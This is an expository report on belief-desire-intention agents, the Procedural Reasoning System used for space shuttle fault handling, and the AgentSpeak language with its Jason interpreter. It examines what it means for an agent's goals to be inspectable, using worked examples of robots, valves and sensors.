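# Belief-desire-intention agents and Soar as precedents for AI agents with inspectable goals

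## Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions as parts of a program

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has adopted as separate data, and uses them to choose its actions. Researchers have built such agents since the 1980s for jobs including fault diagnosis on the space shuttle, telecommunications management and simulated air combat. Soar, a general problem-solving architecture from the same decade, also stores its current goals where a programmer can read them.

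These older designs are relevant today because many agents built on language models also have written goals. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025), a survey of the field, points out that several such agents store a description of the world as text and use it to work out their next action. This text resembles a BDI agent's store of beliefs, even when the developers don't use that word. The record of BDI agents and Soar covers about four decades, long enough to examine what people gained from being able to inspect the programs and where the programs still failed.

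### Why a reasoner with little time makes plans

The BDI design began as a theory about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. A common approach starts from action. When a woman raises her arm to hail a cab, she wants a cab and believes that raising her arm will bring one. On this approach, her intention consists only of the right connection between that desire, that belief and the movement.

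Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, started instead from intentions about the future. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treats intentions as elements of partial plans of action. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), an article that summarises the theory, he asks why people decide things ahead of time. His main answers are that deliberation takes time, which may be short when the moment to act comes, and that people have to coordinate their own activities and coordinate with one another.

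Bratman's example is a traveler who intends to take a flight home on Sunday evening and must decide how to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without weighing its price or comfort. He compares speed and convenience with cost only for the remaining options, a cab or a bus after the meeting. His plan was partial when he adopted it, and he fills it in as Sunday approaches. Bratman requires such plans to be consistent with each other and with the planner's beliefs, and the planner must work out the means in time to carry them out.

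Intentions save effort only if the planner doesn't keep reopening the questions they settled, so they have to resist reconsideration, though not absolutely. Someone who comes to believe that the intended act is impossible must think again. The case is less clear for someone who arrives at a theatre and finds the tickets more expensive than expected but still affordable. Bratman quotes Donald Davidson, who likened an intention to an "interim report" that gives a person no general reason to follow it once the view behind it turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this underrates stability. Reconsidering takes time, and other plans already depend on the old one, so it can be reasonable to go in even if reconsidering would have led the person to choose a concert instead. He adds that people usually settle whether to reconsider by habit rather than deliberation, and he judges the habit by how well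 it serves the person's desires in the long run.

Some philosophers object that an intention is still only a combination of beliefs and desires. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani does not claim to settle that dispute but thinks it hardly matters to a designer, who only needs intentions and mere desires to have different functions in the program. That seems right, and it helps explain how a theory of human planning could serve as an engineering specification.

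### The design of 1988

Bratman, Israel and Pollack wrote that specification in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). They were dissatisfied with both existing planning programs and decision theory. Most planning programs computed a sequence of actions toward a goal on the assumption that the world would not change in the meantime. Decision theory described how an agent should weigh alternatives, but it took the alternatives as given and did not account for the time needed to weigh them.

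The design by Bratman and colleagues has separate stores for beliefs, desires, recipes and adopted plans. The recipes, kept in the plan library, amount to beliefs about which actions produce which effects under which conditions. Bratman and colleagues use the word "plan" only for what the agent has adopted. This distinction matters a lot to anyone reading the program's memory, because a recipe shows only what the agent could do.

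A means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill gaps in the agent's adopted plans, while an opportunity analyzer proposes options when the environment changes. A compatibility filter then discards any proposal that clashes with the adopted plans. In deliberation, the agent weighs the remaining options against each other and forms new intentions. The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation, so Bratman and colleagues are willing to accept a rough one, which may "leak" and let some clashing options through, or "clog" and block some compatible ones.

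A further mechanism, the filter override, can send an option to deliberation even when it clashes with an existing plan. For example, an imaginary robot called Rosie, which repairs computer equipment, brings a new picture tube to replace the one in a faulty terminal. On arrival, Rosie finds that the only problem is the contrast setting. Turning up the contrast clashes with the plan to replace the tube, but it is so much cheaper that reconsidering is worthwhile. Suppose instead that the old tube can be repaired, and that Rosie stops to compare repair with replacement and finds repair slightly better. The benefit may not have justified the effort of comparing them. An override that is triggered easily will waste effort in this way, while one that is seldom triggered will miss opportunities like the contrast adjustment. Bratman and colleagues hold that no architecture can avoid both errors altogether,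 so the designer has to tune the override to the environment.

Their conclusion lists procedures still to be devised, including the override itself and a way to monitor old plans as beliefs change. Cariani finds that later researchers, with some important exceptions, either ignored the override or addressed a slightly different problem. The design, later known as IRMA, was a high-level specification. During the same years, Michael Georgeff and colleagues built the first full implementation of the BDI idea, a separate program called the Procedural Reasoning System.

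### Three attitudes, and whether a program must store them

Georgeff then worked with Anand Rao at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne on the case for treating beliefs, goals and intentions as three separate attitudes. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) presented a formal logic that gave intentions the same standing as beliefs and goals. An earlier logic by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had defined intention in terms of the other two. Rao and Georgeff's logic also blocks some unwanted inferences. For example, an agent can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that a filling always hurts, without having pain as a goal. Treating intentions separately also let Rao and Georgeff write formal rules for when an agent keeps or gives up a commitment.

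They also distinguish goals from desires. Desires may conflict, whereas goals are desires that the agent has chosen, that are consistent with one another and that it believes it can achieve. Agiollo and Omicini use "desires" more loosely, to mean the agent's goals, preferences and values. "Goal" is the plainer word and will do wherever the difference doesn't matter.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, justified beliefs, desires and intentions on engineering grounds. Their example is a program that sequences landings at an airport. It needs a store of beliefs because aircraft report the wind only at certain places and times, and no single reading gives the whole wind field. It needs information about its objectives (its desires) to choose among actions. It needs intentions because wind and traffic can change while it computes a landing sequence or while the aircraft fly it. A program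 that followed decision theory would choose again after every change, which uses up the time for acting. An ordinary program would carry out its first answer to the end, at the risk of following an obsolete sequence. To avoid both problems, the landing program has to store what it last decided, and Rao and Georgeff call that stored decision its intentions.

In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff say that a program must store its beliefs but can generate its objectives with a function when it needs them, without storing them. A system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions also need not contain a data structure for each, so it may have no stored goals to inspect. Rao and Georgeff still recommend separate structures, because they find them useful when the system must communicate with people or other programs and expect them to simplify building, maintenance and verification. The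 argument from limited time therefore supports storing intentions, but a readable goal entry is a design choice, justified in 1995 partly by expected benefits.

### The parts at work in a household

Suppose a laundry robot has the entry "laundry dry by six" in its goal store. A goal is an entry that states something the agent is to achieve, test or maintain. The robot's beliefs are entries about the world, such as that the wash has finished, the dryer is free and it is not raining. A belief may be false, for instance because a leaf covers the rain sensor. Calling these entries beliefs does not imply that the robot has an inner life, and Rao and Georgeff allow a belief store to be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions.

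The robot's plan library is its set of ready-made plans, including two for drying clothes. In one, the robot carries the basket outside and pegs the clothes on the line. In the other, it loads the dryer and starts it. Each plan has a plan context, which is what the agent must believe before it may use the plan. The robot must believe that it isn't raining to use the line, and that the dryer is free to use the dryer.

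The interpreter is the fixed program that processes the beliefs, goals, plans and intentions, and it contains nothing specific to laundry. Rao and Georgeff's version runs in a loop. It reads the waiting events, lists the options they open up, selects some and adds them to the intentions. It then executes a step, collects new external events, and drops the goals and intentions that have succeeded or become impossible.

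Suppose the interpreter selects the line plan. The robot now has an intention, which consists of the goal it has committed to and the partly executed plan it is using to achieve it. Rain begins when four shirts are on the line. The robot's belief about the weather changes, and the context of the line plan no longer holds. If somebody has already written a plan for rain on half-hung washing and put it in the library, the robot brings the clothes in and uses the dryer. If the library has no such plan, and the interpreter checks contexts only when it selects a plan, the robot keeps hanging shirts in the rain.

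The same robot could work without a goal entry. A purely reactive controller maps current readings directly to actions. For example, it could send the robot outside with the basket when the clothes are wet and the weather is dry. Bratman and colleagues mention contemporaries, including Rodney Brooks, who compiled knowledge in advance so that a system had no explicit symbols to manipulate while it ran. Whoever wrote the robot's rules wants dry laundry, but the robot need not store that goal.

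With a neural network, the developer might reward dry clothes during training and penalise wet ones until the network reliably picks good actions. Training produces a set of numerical weights. Agiollo and Omicini distinguish networks on this basis from symbolic programs, which manipulate symbols that a person can interpret. The network may well contain something that works as a goal, but its format doesn't require a separate entry for one, and nobody can open the weights and find a line that reads "laundry dry by six".

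BDI agents can also have purposes that are not in the goal store. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995, in which the agent for each aircraft aimed to meet an assigned arrival time. There were many ways to meet that time, but the agent's plan library included only the most fuel-efficient ones. The programmers had built fuel economy into the library, so it could shape the flight path without any entry in the goal store.

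### Four things that "inspectable" can mean

People who call an agent's goals inspectable may mean any of four abilities. An agent can offer one without the others, and this report judges each system below on all four.

A person may be able to read the current goal. For the laundry robot, this requires that the goal's entry be legible and be the one the interpreter is using. But reading the goal can reveal little about a system's preferences. In OASIS, a reader who found the arrival time would still not have found the preference for saving fuel.

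A person may be able to trace an action back to the goal behind it. When the robot crosses the garden with a basket, its memory shows that this step belongs to the line plan, which the interpreter adopted for the goal "laundry dry by six". Rao and Georgeff's practical system keeps each intention as a stack of hierarchically related plans, so the connection exists while the agent acts. A person can follow it a week later only if someone kept a log.

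Proof requires more, because it must cover behaviour that nobody has yet observed, such as a guarantee that the robot never leaves washing out overnight. It requires an exact description of the interpreter, the plans and the environment. Rao and Georgeff make their claim about verifiable agents conditional on knowing how the environment changes. A legible goal is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for such a proof, since one can also prove things about a small set of reactive rules.

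The remaining ability is to edit the goal and get the expected change in behaviour. If the owner changes the deadline from "six" to "noon", the robot should favour the dryer, but it will do so only if a plan context or the selection procedure takes the deadline into account. Otherwise, the robot will still carry the basket out to the line, even though the owner can read the new deadline in the goal.

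## The Procedural Reasoning System and faults on the space shuttle

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) is a real program with the same parts as the laundry robot. Georgeff worked on it with Amy Lansky and others at SRI International, a research institute in California. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987), Georgeff and Lansky describe running it on a mobile robot called Flakey, which played the role of an astronaut's assistant on a space station. If a malfunction light came on for one of the station's jets while Flakey was fetching a wrench, the robot had to deal with the jet before going back for the wrench.

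In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* (1990), Georgeff and Félix Ingrand took on the larger task of automating the written procedures that astronauts followed to deal with faults in the shuttle's reaction control system. This system turns the spacecraft by firing small jets, and at least four mission controllers watched it throughout a normal flight.

### Beliefs, goals and Knowledge Areas

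PRS stores its beliefs in a database of logical statements. If the agent believes that valve v1 is closed, the database contains `(position v1 cl)`. A goal is a similar statement with an operator in front of it.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(! C)` | achieve condition C |
| `(? C)` | test whether C is true |
| `(^ C)` | wait until C is true |
| `(=> C)` | conclude that C is true and store it as a belief |

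The goal of closing the valve is therefore `(! (position v1 cl))`, and a reader who knows the notation can easily tell it from the belief that the valve is already closed. The 1987 version also had `(# C)`, the goal of keeping condition `C` true throughout.

The plans in the PRS library are called Knowledge Areas, a name Georgeff and Lansky kept for historical reasons. Each has an invocation condition and a body. The invocation condition specifies what must happen before the agent may use the plan, usually the arrival of a new goal, a new belief or both. The body is a graph of arrows leading from a start point to one or more end points, and each arrow is labeled with a subgoal. To execute the plan, the agent achieves every subgoal along one path. Languages derived from PRS, such as AgentSpeak, also pair a trigger with a body.

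Because the arrows carry subgoals instead of fixed commands, the agent can choose how to achieve each one when it gets there. For example, two redundant lines feed helium into each propellant tank, and a regulator on each line reduces the pressure from about 3,000 to about 245 pounds per square inch (psi). When the regulator on line A fails, pressure in the tank rises past 300 psi. The procedure for this fault has subgoals to close the valves on both lines, since both are sometimes open. In Georgeff and Ingrand's example, the database already shows valve B as closed, so PRS counts that subgoal as achieved without doing anything. It then has valve B opened to restore the helium supply and waits for the pressure to fall below 300 psi before the flight computers take control of the valve, because they would shut it again if they took over earlier.

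The intention structure contains the agent's intentions. It can hold several at once, in a partial order, and the agent must finish or drop an earlier one before starting any that depend on it. An intention may also be suspended until some condition becomes true or the agent explicitly activates it.

The interpreter connects these parts in a loop like the laundry robot's. It compares new beliefs and goals with each procedure's invocation conditions to find the procedures that apply. *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* (Georgeff and Ingrand, 1989) explains that PRS normally sticks with the means it has chosen even if a better one becomes available. This default applies Bratman's argument about limited time.

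### Closing a valve

Georgeff and Ingrand used two copies of PRS, which ran in parallel and exchanged messages. They named one RCS, after the thruster system, and gave it most of the malfunction procedures. The other, INTERFACE, handled the sensors, switches and valve indicators. These indicators, known as talkbacks, show whether a valve is open or closed. They show "barberpole" briefly while a valve is moving, but this display can also mean that something is wrong.

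Closing one valve on the forward oxidizer tank involves the following steps:

1. RCS sends INTERFACE the message `(request RCS (! (position frcs-ox-tk-isol-12-valve cl)))`.
2. The request triggers a procedure called Open or Close Valve. INTERFACE asks the astronaut to move the switch to "closed" and waits for the talkback to show the same position.
3. The astronaut moves the switch, but the valve needs about two seconds to follow. The talkback still shows "open", and this mismatch triggers a procedure that checks for a switch problem. It becomes a separate intention.
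4. A fraction of a second later, the talkback changes to barberpole. This triggers another checking procedure and adds another intention, which suspends itself until the switch and talkback agree or 10 seconds have passed.
5. If the talkback still shows barberpole after that, INTERFACE warns the astronaut or a mission controller. If the valve has closed normally, the checking procedure disappears from the intention structure, and INTERFACE reports to RCS that the valve is closed.

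Georgeff and Ingrand say the checking procedure fails when the valve closes normally, because the fault it tests for is absent. Anyone reading a record of failed procedures would need to know that this failure means the valve closed normally.

Their picture of the intention structure partway through contains four intentions: the valve request, the two checks and a task called Meta Selector that orders the others. An operator could see from it what INTERFACE was doing and which event had started each task. The reason for closing the valve is harder to find, because facts triggered all four intentions, and even the request arrived as a fact about RCS's desires. The goal that the closure serves, such as isolating a leak, is held in RCS, so a reader would have to follow the message back to RCS and examine the intentions there to find the purpose of the astronaut's instruction.

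The goal entry also refers to the valve, but the program checks the talkback to decide whether the goal has been met. Georgeff and Ingrand note that a faulty feedback circuit can make the talkback wrong. If the talkback wrongly showed "closed", INTERFACE would report success while the valve was still open.

Editing this goal should change what the system does, within limits. The procedure has a variable for the valve position, so changing `cl` to the symbol for "open" in the request should make INTERFACE ask the astronaut to open the valve. The switch also has a setting that gives the flight computers control, but according to a note attached to the procedure, the procedure does not cover that setting. An operator who wrote that setting into the goal would need a different procedure in the library. Georgeff and Ingrand do not report any experiment with editing goals this way.

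### A pressure sensor jammed at 170 psi

In the next example, a pressure sensor on the oxidizer tank jams at 170 psi while the real pressure stays at its normal 245, and the low reading sets off a false low-pressure alarm. RCS starts its procedure for that alarm, whose first step is to request the pressure from INTERFACE to confirm that the alarm is valid.

Meanwhile, INTERFACE has detected that the tank's two sensors disagree. Its procedure is to wait a few seconds in case the mismatch is temporary, then check whether either reading is outside normal limits and, if one is, treat that sensor as faulty. It therefore discards the 170 psi reading and reports 245 psi to RCS, which concludes that the alarm was false.

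This works only if INTERFACE checks the sensors before it answers RCS. If it answered first, it would average the two readings and report about 207 psi, which is not the tank's actual pressure. Georgeff and Ingrand prevented this by marking certain procedures, including the sensor check, as "safety handlers", which must run before other tasks.

The shuttle's computers also use the jammed sensor to detect excess pressure, so its failure triggers another procedure without anyone giving INTERFACE a new goal. This procedure is based on a flight rule that protection against overpressure is lost while the sensor is out of action.

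Astronauts and mission controllers used the same rule for finding the bad sensor, but it can go wrong. If the tank had fallen to 170 psi and the other sensor had jammed at 245, INTERFACE would discard the correct reading and dismiss a genuine alarm. PRS also had procedures that compare sensors upstream and downstream, but it used them only when a tank had no second sensor. An engineer could find this weakness because the procedures are explicit and can be read, but reading the goal of checking the pressure would not reveal it.

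### Procedures that order other procedures

Meta Selector is a metalevel procedure, which means it operates on the agent's own beliefs, goals and intentions. It has the same format as a procedure for closing a valve. *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems* (Ingrand and Georgeff, 1990) explains how the interpreter invokes such procedures.

Suppose the request for a pressure reading and the sensor mismatch arrive in the same cycle. The interpreter makes a list of the two procedures that apply and stores it as a belief. Because the list has more than one entry, it triggers Meta Selector. The interpreter then replaces the list with a new one that contains only Meta Selector and checks whether the new list triggers anything else. If it doesn't, Meta Selector runs and puts the sensor check ahead of the reply to RCS.

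If several metalevel procedures had applied, further metalevel procedures could have chosen among them. The interpreter repeats this step at higher levels until nothing new applies, then picks at random from the last list. Without any metalevel procedures, it would pick at random between checking the sensors and answering RCS.

This makes priorities difficult to read from the goals. Neither the request for a pressure reading nor the task of checking the sensors has a rank. Their order comes from a label on one procedure and from the rule in Meta Selector, so a reader has to find both. The intention structure shows the order once the agent has set it, but another event may change it. Unless a metalevel procedure overrides the default, a suspended intention starts running as soon as its condition becomes true and suspends whatever was running before.

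Past decisions can also be hard to review. When the interpreter replaces its list of applicable procedures, the old list disappears from the database. Unless a metalevel procedure has kept a copy in its variables, an operator may see what the agent chose without seeing the alternatives. If the interpreter chose at random, it had no reason for picking one procedure over the others.

Georgeff and Ingrand accept these complications because they want quick defaults that better knowledge can override. They compare this to the filter and override of Bratman and colleagues. An agent that runs its metalevel procedures often will be cautious and take longer to choose, while one that rarely runs them will act more boldly. How cautious an agent is depends on invocation conditions spread through the library, and no goal entry records it.

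### What an operator could read

In 1990, Georgeff and Ingrand wrote that a system for this job should explain its proposed actions in terms that astronauts and mission controllers already use. Their requirements included displaying diagrams of the equipment, the procedures the system intends to execute and the parameter values behind its judgment. Their paper shows the intention structure as a labelled graph and several procedures as diagrams with notes in English. The paper includes no test of how well an astronaut could follow any of this during a fault.

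The shuttle's manuals probably did much to make PRS readable. RCS contained most of the malfunction procedures roughly as the manuals gave them, so an astronaut who knew the manuals would have recognised much of what it was doing. Georgeff and Ingrand put the sensor checks and switch operations in INTERFACE to keep RCS's procedures clean and easy to understand. But an explanation of the false alarm has to cover both agents.

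### Reaction times and tests

Georgeff and Ingrand could also prove something about the program's speed. Let *p* be the longest time that any single action takes, *n* the largest number of events that can arrive per second, and *t* the longest time that the interpreter needs to find the procedures that apply to one event. An event may have to wait for an action to finish and for the interpreter to process the other events that arrive meanwhile. If the longest delay is *R*, at most *nR* events arrive during it, so

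*R* = *p* + *nRt*, which gives *R* = *p* / (1 − *nt*).

For example, if an action takes at most one second, matching takes a tenth of a second and five events arrive per second, PRS will detect within two seconds any event that can trigger a procedure. At ten events per second, *nt* equals 1 and the formula gives no limit. The proof covers only detection. Ingrand and Georgeff point out that a response can take arbitrarily long to finish, although suitable metalevel procedures can guarantee a limit. Even a timely response may be wrong, as with the sensor rule.

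All the results come from simulation. Georgeff and Ingrand built a simulator that could reproduce misread sensors, stuck valves, leaks and regulator failures. They report that PRS detected and recovered from most possible malfunctions of the thruster system. In a timed run of about six minutes, Ingrand and Georgeff tested a failed pressure sensor, a regulator failure and a leaking manifold. PRS took less than one second to detect each event, and less than one more second to find the applicable procedures. Mission controllers who evaluated the system found that it carried out procedures much faster than a person could.

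Georgeff and Ingrand call this a "severe and positive test". It is good evidence that PRS could handle several tasks at once and switch between them quickly, but much weaker evidence that it could handle unfamiliar faults, because the simulator produced the kinds of fault for which the library already had procedures. In their 1989 paper, they describe the way PRS chose between courses of action as quite a weak form of planning, which was enough here because the agent had such a rich set of procedures.

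They also say that critical research problems had to be solved before PRS would be reliable enough for real space operations. The library did not yet cover every malfunction procedure and flight rule for the thrusters, and tests on the main shuttle simulators at NASA's Johnson Space Center were still to come. Ingrand and Georgeff later reported that testing at Johnson was under way. They add that they had not yet studied how different defaults and metalevel procedures change the agent's behaviour, or tried enough kinds of task to know where their choices would work. *An architecture for real-time reasoning and system control* (Ingrand, Georgeff and Rao, 1992) lists further applications, including air traffic management and faults in a telecommunications network.

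NASA also planned its own evaluation, on the shuttle's manipulator arm. *Reaction control system/remote manipulator system automation* (Hiers, 1990) describes a project to put the arm's malfunction procedures into PRS, build an interface for the crew and run fault scenarios on a high-fidelity simulator at Johnson. The abstract describes these tests as future work and gives no findings, so it doesn't show whether the thruster results carried over to the arm. Researchers at Johnson were still working on automating the arm's procedures seven years later. *Using a Robot Control Architecture to Automate Space Shuttle Operations* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Whitney, 1997) reports preliminary results from a program that tracked the crew's steps and was built on a different architecture, 3T.

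## AgentSpeak: how a goal triggers a plan

PRS was a working program, but no published account specified exactly what its interpreter would do. Rao and Georgeff's logics were exact, but they described rational agents in general, and nobody could run them. In 1996, Rao defined a small programming language, AgentSpeak(L), to connect the two. It expresses the beliefs, goals, triggered plans and intentions of PRS in logic programming notation, so that a definition can state exactly how each step of the interpreter changes the agent's memory. Researchers later used this precision for model checking, an automatic search through all of a program's possible runs.

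To keep the language small, Rao made plans sequences instead of graphs. He left out metalevel procedures, like the one that ordered tasks on the shuttle, and goals of keeping a condition true. At first, AgentSpeak(L) existed only on paper, with no interpreter. D'Inverno and Luck (1998), in *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)*, found omissions in Rao's account and built a more detailed model because they still saw a gap between the formal theories of BDI agents and the systems people had built.

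### The form of a plan

Every AgentSpeak plan has the same layout:

```
triggering event : context <- body.
```

The triggering event is a change in the agent's beliefs or goals. A plus sign marks an addition and a minus sign a deletion. As in PRS, `!` marks a goal to achieve something and `?` a goal to test something. The context is a condition on beliefs, as in the laundry robot example. The body lists actions and subgoals in order.

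The following library belongs to an imaginary greenhouse robot that waters trays of seedlings. The word after each `@` is the plan's name, and `T` is a variable that can stand for any tray.

```
@notice    +dry(T)        : true       <- !moist(T).
@water     +!moist(T)     : true       <- !filled(can); pour(T).
@tap       +!filled(can)  : mains_on   <- use_tap.
@barrel    +!filled(can)  : rainwater  <- use_barrel.
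@fallback  -!filled(can)  : rainwater  <- use_barrel.
```

When the robot comes to believe that a tray is dry, the `notice` plan adds the goal of making the tray moist. The robot pursues that goal with the `water` plan, which is to fill the can and pour. One plan for filling the can applies when the mains supply is on, and another applies when there is rainwater in the barrel. The last plan applies when an attempt to fill the can has failed.

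### The reasoning cycle

The interpreter repeats one cycle for as long as the agent runs. Williams, in *The Jason Interpreter*, a lecture at the University of Liverpool, goes through the cycle as Jason, the best-known AgentSpeak interpreter, carries it out:

1. The agent perceives its surroundings and receives a list of logical statements, such as `dry(tray1)`.
2. It updates its beliefs, adding statements that are new in the list and removing perceived ones that have dropped out of it. Each change creates an event.
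3. It selects one waiting event.
4. It finds the relevant plans, which are those whose trigger matches the event.
5. It keeps the applicable ones, whose context follows from its current beliefs.
6. It chooses one of these.
7. It pushes the chosen plan onto an intention's stack. A change in perception starts a new stack, while a plan for a subgoal goes on top of the plan that needed the subgoal.
8. It selects one intention and executes one step of the plan at the top.

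If that step is an action, the agent performs it. If it is a subgoal, the interpreter creates an event for it and suspends the stack until it finds a plan in a later cycle.

### Watering a tray

The greenhouse robot starts with no events or intentions and two beliefs, `mains_on` and `rainwater`, which its sensors keep confirming. The run below follows Jason's rules for failure, because Rao's syntax allowed triggers like `-!filled(can)` but Rao did not define what they meant. For simplicity, the result of every action arrives within the same cycle. Each printout shows the state at the end of a cycle, with the top of the stack first.

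In cycle 1, a soil sensor reports `dry(tray1)`. This new belief creates an event, for which `notice` is the only relevant plan. The interpreter starts an intention with `notice` and executes the plan's only step, a subgoal.

```
beliefs:    mains_on, rainwater, dry(tray1)
events:     +!moist(tray1)
intention:  notice    !moist(tray1)
```

In cycle 2, the interpreter selects the new event and puts `water` on top of `notice`. The first step of `water` is also a subgoal.

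```
beliefs:    mains_on, rainwater, dry(tray1)
events:     +!filled(can)
intention:  water     !filled(can); pour(tray1)
            notice    !moist(tray1)
```

In cycle 3, `tap` and `barrel` are both relevant and applicable. Jason takes `tap` because it comes first in the program. The robot tries the tap, but the valve is stuck and the action fails.

```
beliefs:    mains_on, rainwater, dry(tray1)
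events:     -!filled(can)
intention:  tap       use_tap (failed)
            water     !filled(can); pour(tray1)
            notice    !moist(tray1)
```

In cycle 4, the failure event triggers `fallback`, which the interpreter places on top of the failed `tap` plan. The robot fills the can from the barrel, which completes `fallback`. The interpreter then removes both plans, along with `!filled(can)` from the body of `water`.

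```
beliefs:    mains_on, rainwater, dry(tray1)
events:     none
intention:  water     pour(tray1)
            notice    !moist(tray1)
```

In cycle 5, the robot tips the can over the tray, but a leaf blocks the spout and no water comes out. The arm moved as instructed, so the action counts as a success. This completes `water`, which completes `notice`.

```
beliefs:    mains_on, rainwater, dry(tray1)
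events:     none
intention:  none
```

The goal is gone and the tray is still dry. In cycle 6, the sensor reports `dry(tray1)` again, but the robot already believes it, so its beliefs don't change, there is no event, and `notice` does not run. The robot will stand next to the dry tray until another event leads to watering.

### Procedural goals

The goal `!moist(tray1)` was procedural, meaning that it served only to trigger plans and counted as done when a plan finished. *Plan Patterns for Declarative Goals in AgentSpeak* (Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, 2006) points out that goals in AgentSpeak are normally procedural. Although `moist(tray1)` looks like a statement about the soil, the interpreter never compares it with the robot's beliefs.

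This matters at the start of a plan as well as at the end. If the robot had received the goal when it already believed `moist(tray1)`, it would still have filled the can and poured. PRS, by contrast, did nothing about valve B on the shuttle once it believed the valve was closed. An AgentSpeak programmer who wants the agent to check whether it already believes a goal is met has to write that check into the plans.

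Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge (2006) show in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns* that a programmer can end a plan with a test such as `?moist(tray1)`, so that the plan fails unless the agent believes the tray is moist. They don't want the interpreter to impose such a test on every goal, since a plan that works as a plain procedure is often useful. That is reasonable for a goal like `!greet(visitor)`, which names no lasting state for the agent to check. But a reader can't tell from the goal alone whether it stands for a state to reach or a procedure to run.

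Jason's terminology also blurs the distinction between finishing a plan and achieving its goal. Jason's release notes (2024) list the states that the interpreter reports for a goal, and explain "finished" as meaning that the goal has been achieved, for example because a plan for it has finished. In the greenhouse, Jason would report `moist(tray1)` as finished in cycle 5. A reader of that report would also have to check the robot's beliefs to discover that it still held `dry(tray1)`.

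AgentSpeak also holds a goal as a waiting event, and then as a line in an intention while the agent works on it, rather than in a separate store of goals. Anyone examining the robot's memory during cycle 3 could read the goal and follow the stack from `use_tap` down to the dry tray that started the process. After cycle 5 there would be nothing left to read, because the interpreter had deleted the whole intention.

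Editing a goal works only if the library has a plan whose trigger matches the new goal. Changing `+!moist(tray1)` to `+!moist(tray2)` at the end of cycle 1 would send the water to the other tray, since `water` has a variable in that position. Changing it to `+!soaked(tray1)` would make the attempt fail at once because no plan has a matching trigger, even if a person would understand the request.

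### What steers the agent besides its goals

The robot tried the tap first only because of the order of two lines in its program. If the programmer had put `barrel` above `tap`, the robot would have used rainwater and never touched the stuck valve. Its goals would have been the same. The program doesn't show whether the programmer put `tap` first because of a considered preference for mains water or without any preference.

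Contexts have a similar effect. In an example by Hübner and colleagues, a robot may use its plan for going to a location only while its battery charge is above 0.2. The goal names only the location, so a concern for the battery limits the robot's travel without being one of its current goals. Programmers also tighten contexts simply to make the interpreter choose the plan they prefer. A reader then can't be sure whether a condition is there because the plan would fail otherwise or because the programmer preferred another plan.

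Rao's definition leaves three choices to selection functions: which event to handle, which applicable plan to adopt and which intention to execute. He expected these functions to differ from agent to agent. By default, Jason handles events in order of arrival, takes the first applicable plan in the program and executes one step of each intention in turn.

The choice of intention can decide whether an agent succeeds. Suppose two trays dry out at about the same time, and filling the can takes several cycles. The robot has two intentions that share one can. It may start filling the can for the second tray while it is still filling it for the first, pour all the water onto the first tray, and then tip an empty can over the second. With the same goals, a selection function that completed one intention before starting the other would get water to both trays, provided the spout was clear.

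Williams suggests that a custom function could rank intentions by expected utility, a measure of how good their likely results are. This ranking would be closer to a statement of the agent's priorities than anything in its goals, but in Jason it would be Java code outside the AgentSpeak program. Jason also lets programmers customise a filter on incoming messages. An agent can use the filter to ignore another agent, so that the other agent's requests never become goals.

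PRS arguably did better here, because an engineer could read its rule for ordering tasks in the library. Rao's language is simpler partly because it leaves such rules out. Someone who reads a full AgentSpeak program, including its beliefs and goals, can therefore tell what the agent may do in a situation but needs the selection functions to predict which option it will choose.

### Failure plans in Jason

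Jason, developed by Jomi Hübner and Rafael Bordini, is an open-source interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak, according to its website. Its most important addition to AgentSpeak for everyday programming is probably the failure plan, such as `fallback`.

Hübner and colleagues distinguish three causes of failure: the agent has no relevant or applicable plan for a goal, a test finds that an expected belief is missing, or an action fails. In each case, Jason creates a deletion event for the goal whose plan failed and looks for a plan with that trigger. Without `fallback`, the greenhouse robot would have given up on the tray in cycle 4, even though the `barrel` plan was in the library and its context was true, because Jason tries an alternative only if a failure plan leads to it.

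Some other platforms list the applicable plans when they choose the first one, and work through the list if it fails. Jason's FAQ gives two reasons not to do this. The agent's beliefs may have changed since the list was made, so that a plan on it would no longer work. Actions also change the world, so the agent may have to clean up after a failed plan before trying another. If the tap had failed by spraying water over the floor, the robot might need to mop before fetching the rainwater.

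The simplest failure plan just sets the same goal again:

```
-!filled(can) : true <- !filled(can).
```

In the greenhouse, this would be a mistake because the robot would still believe `mains_on`, so it would choose `tap` again and keep returning to the stuck valve. To prevent this, the programmer has to record which plans the agent has already tried, either as beliefs or in a custom selection function. How long the agent persists therefore depends on the details of its failure plans, and the goal `!filled(can)` is the same whether the agent gives up at once or never stops trying.

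A failure plan can also fail, for instance if the barrel's pump is broken too. Before Jason 2.5, released in 2020, the interpreter then deleted the whole intention. It now searches further down the stack for a goal with its own failure plan and deletes the intention only if it finds none. The greenhouse robot has no failure plan for `!moist(tray1)`, so it would print a message to the console and delete the intention.

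### The mind inspector

Jason also has a debugging tool called the mind inspector, which displays an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. In debug mode, all agents pause after each cycle until the programmer clicks a button, so a person could follow the greenhouse run as the printouts above show it. Outside debug mode, the inspector can show the agent's state in a window or a browser, or save it to files.

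The saved files help a person trace an action back to its goal a week later, but how much they help depends on how often the inspector saves. It can save at every cycle or at an interval set in milliseconds. Jason's FAQ gives an example of a window that updates every two seconds. An agent that runs many cycles in that time could adopt a plan, fail and recover between two updates.

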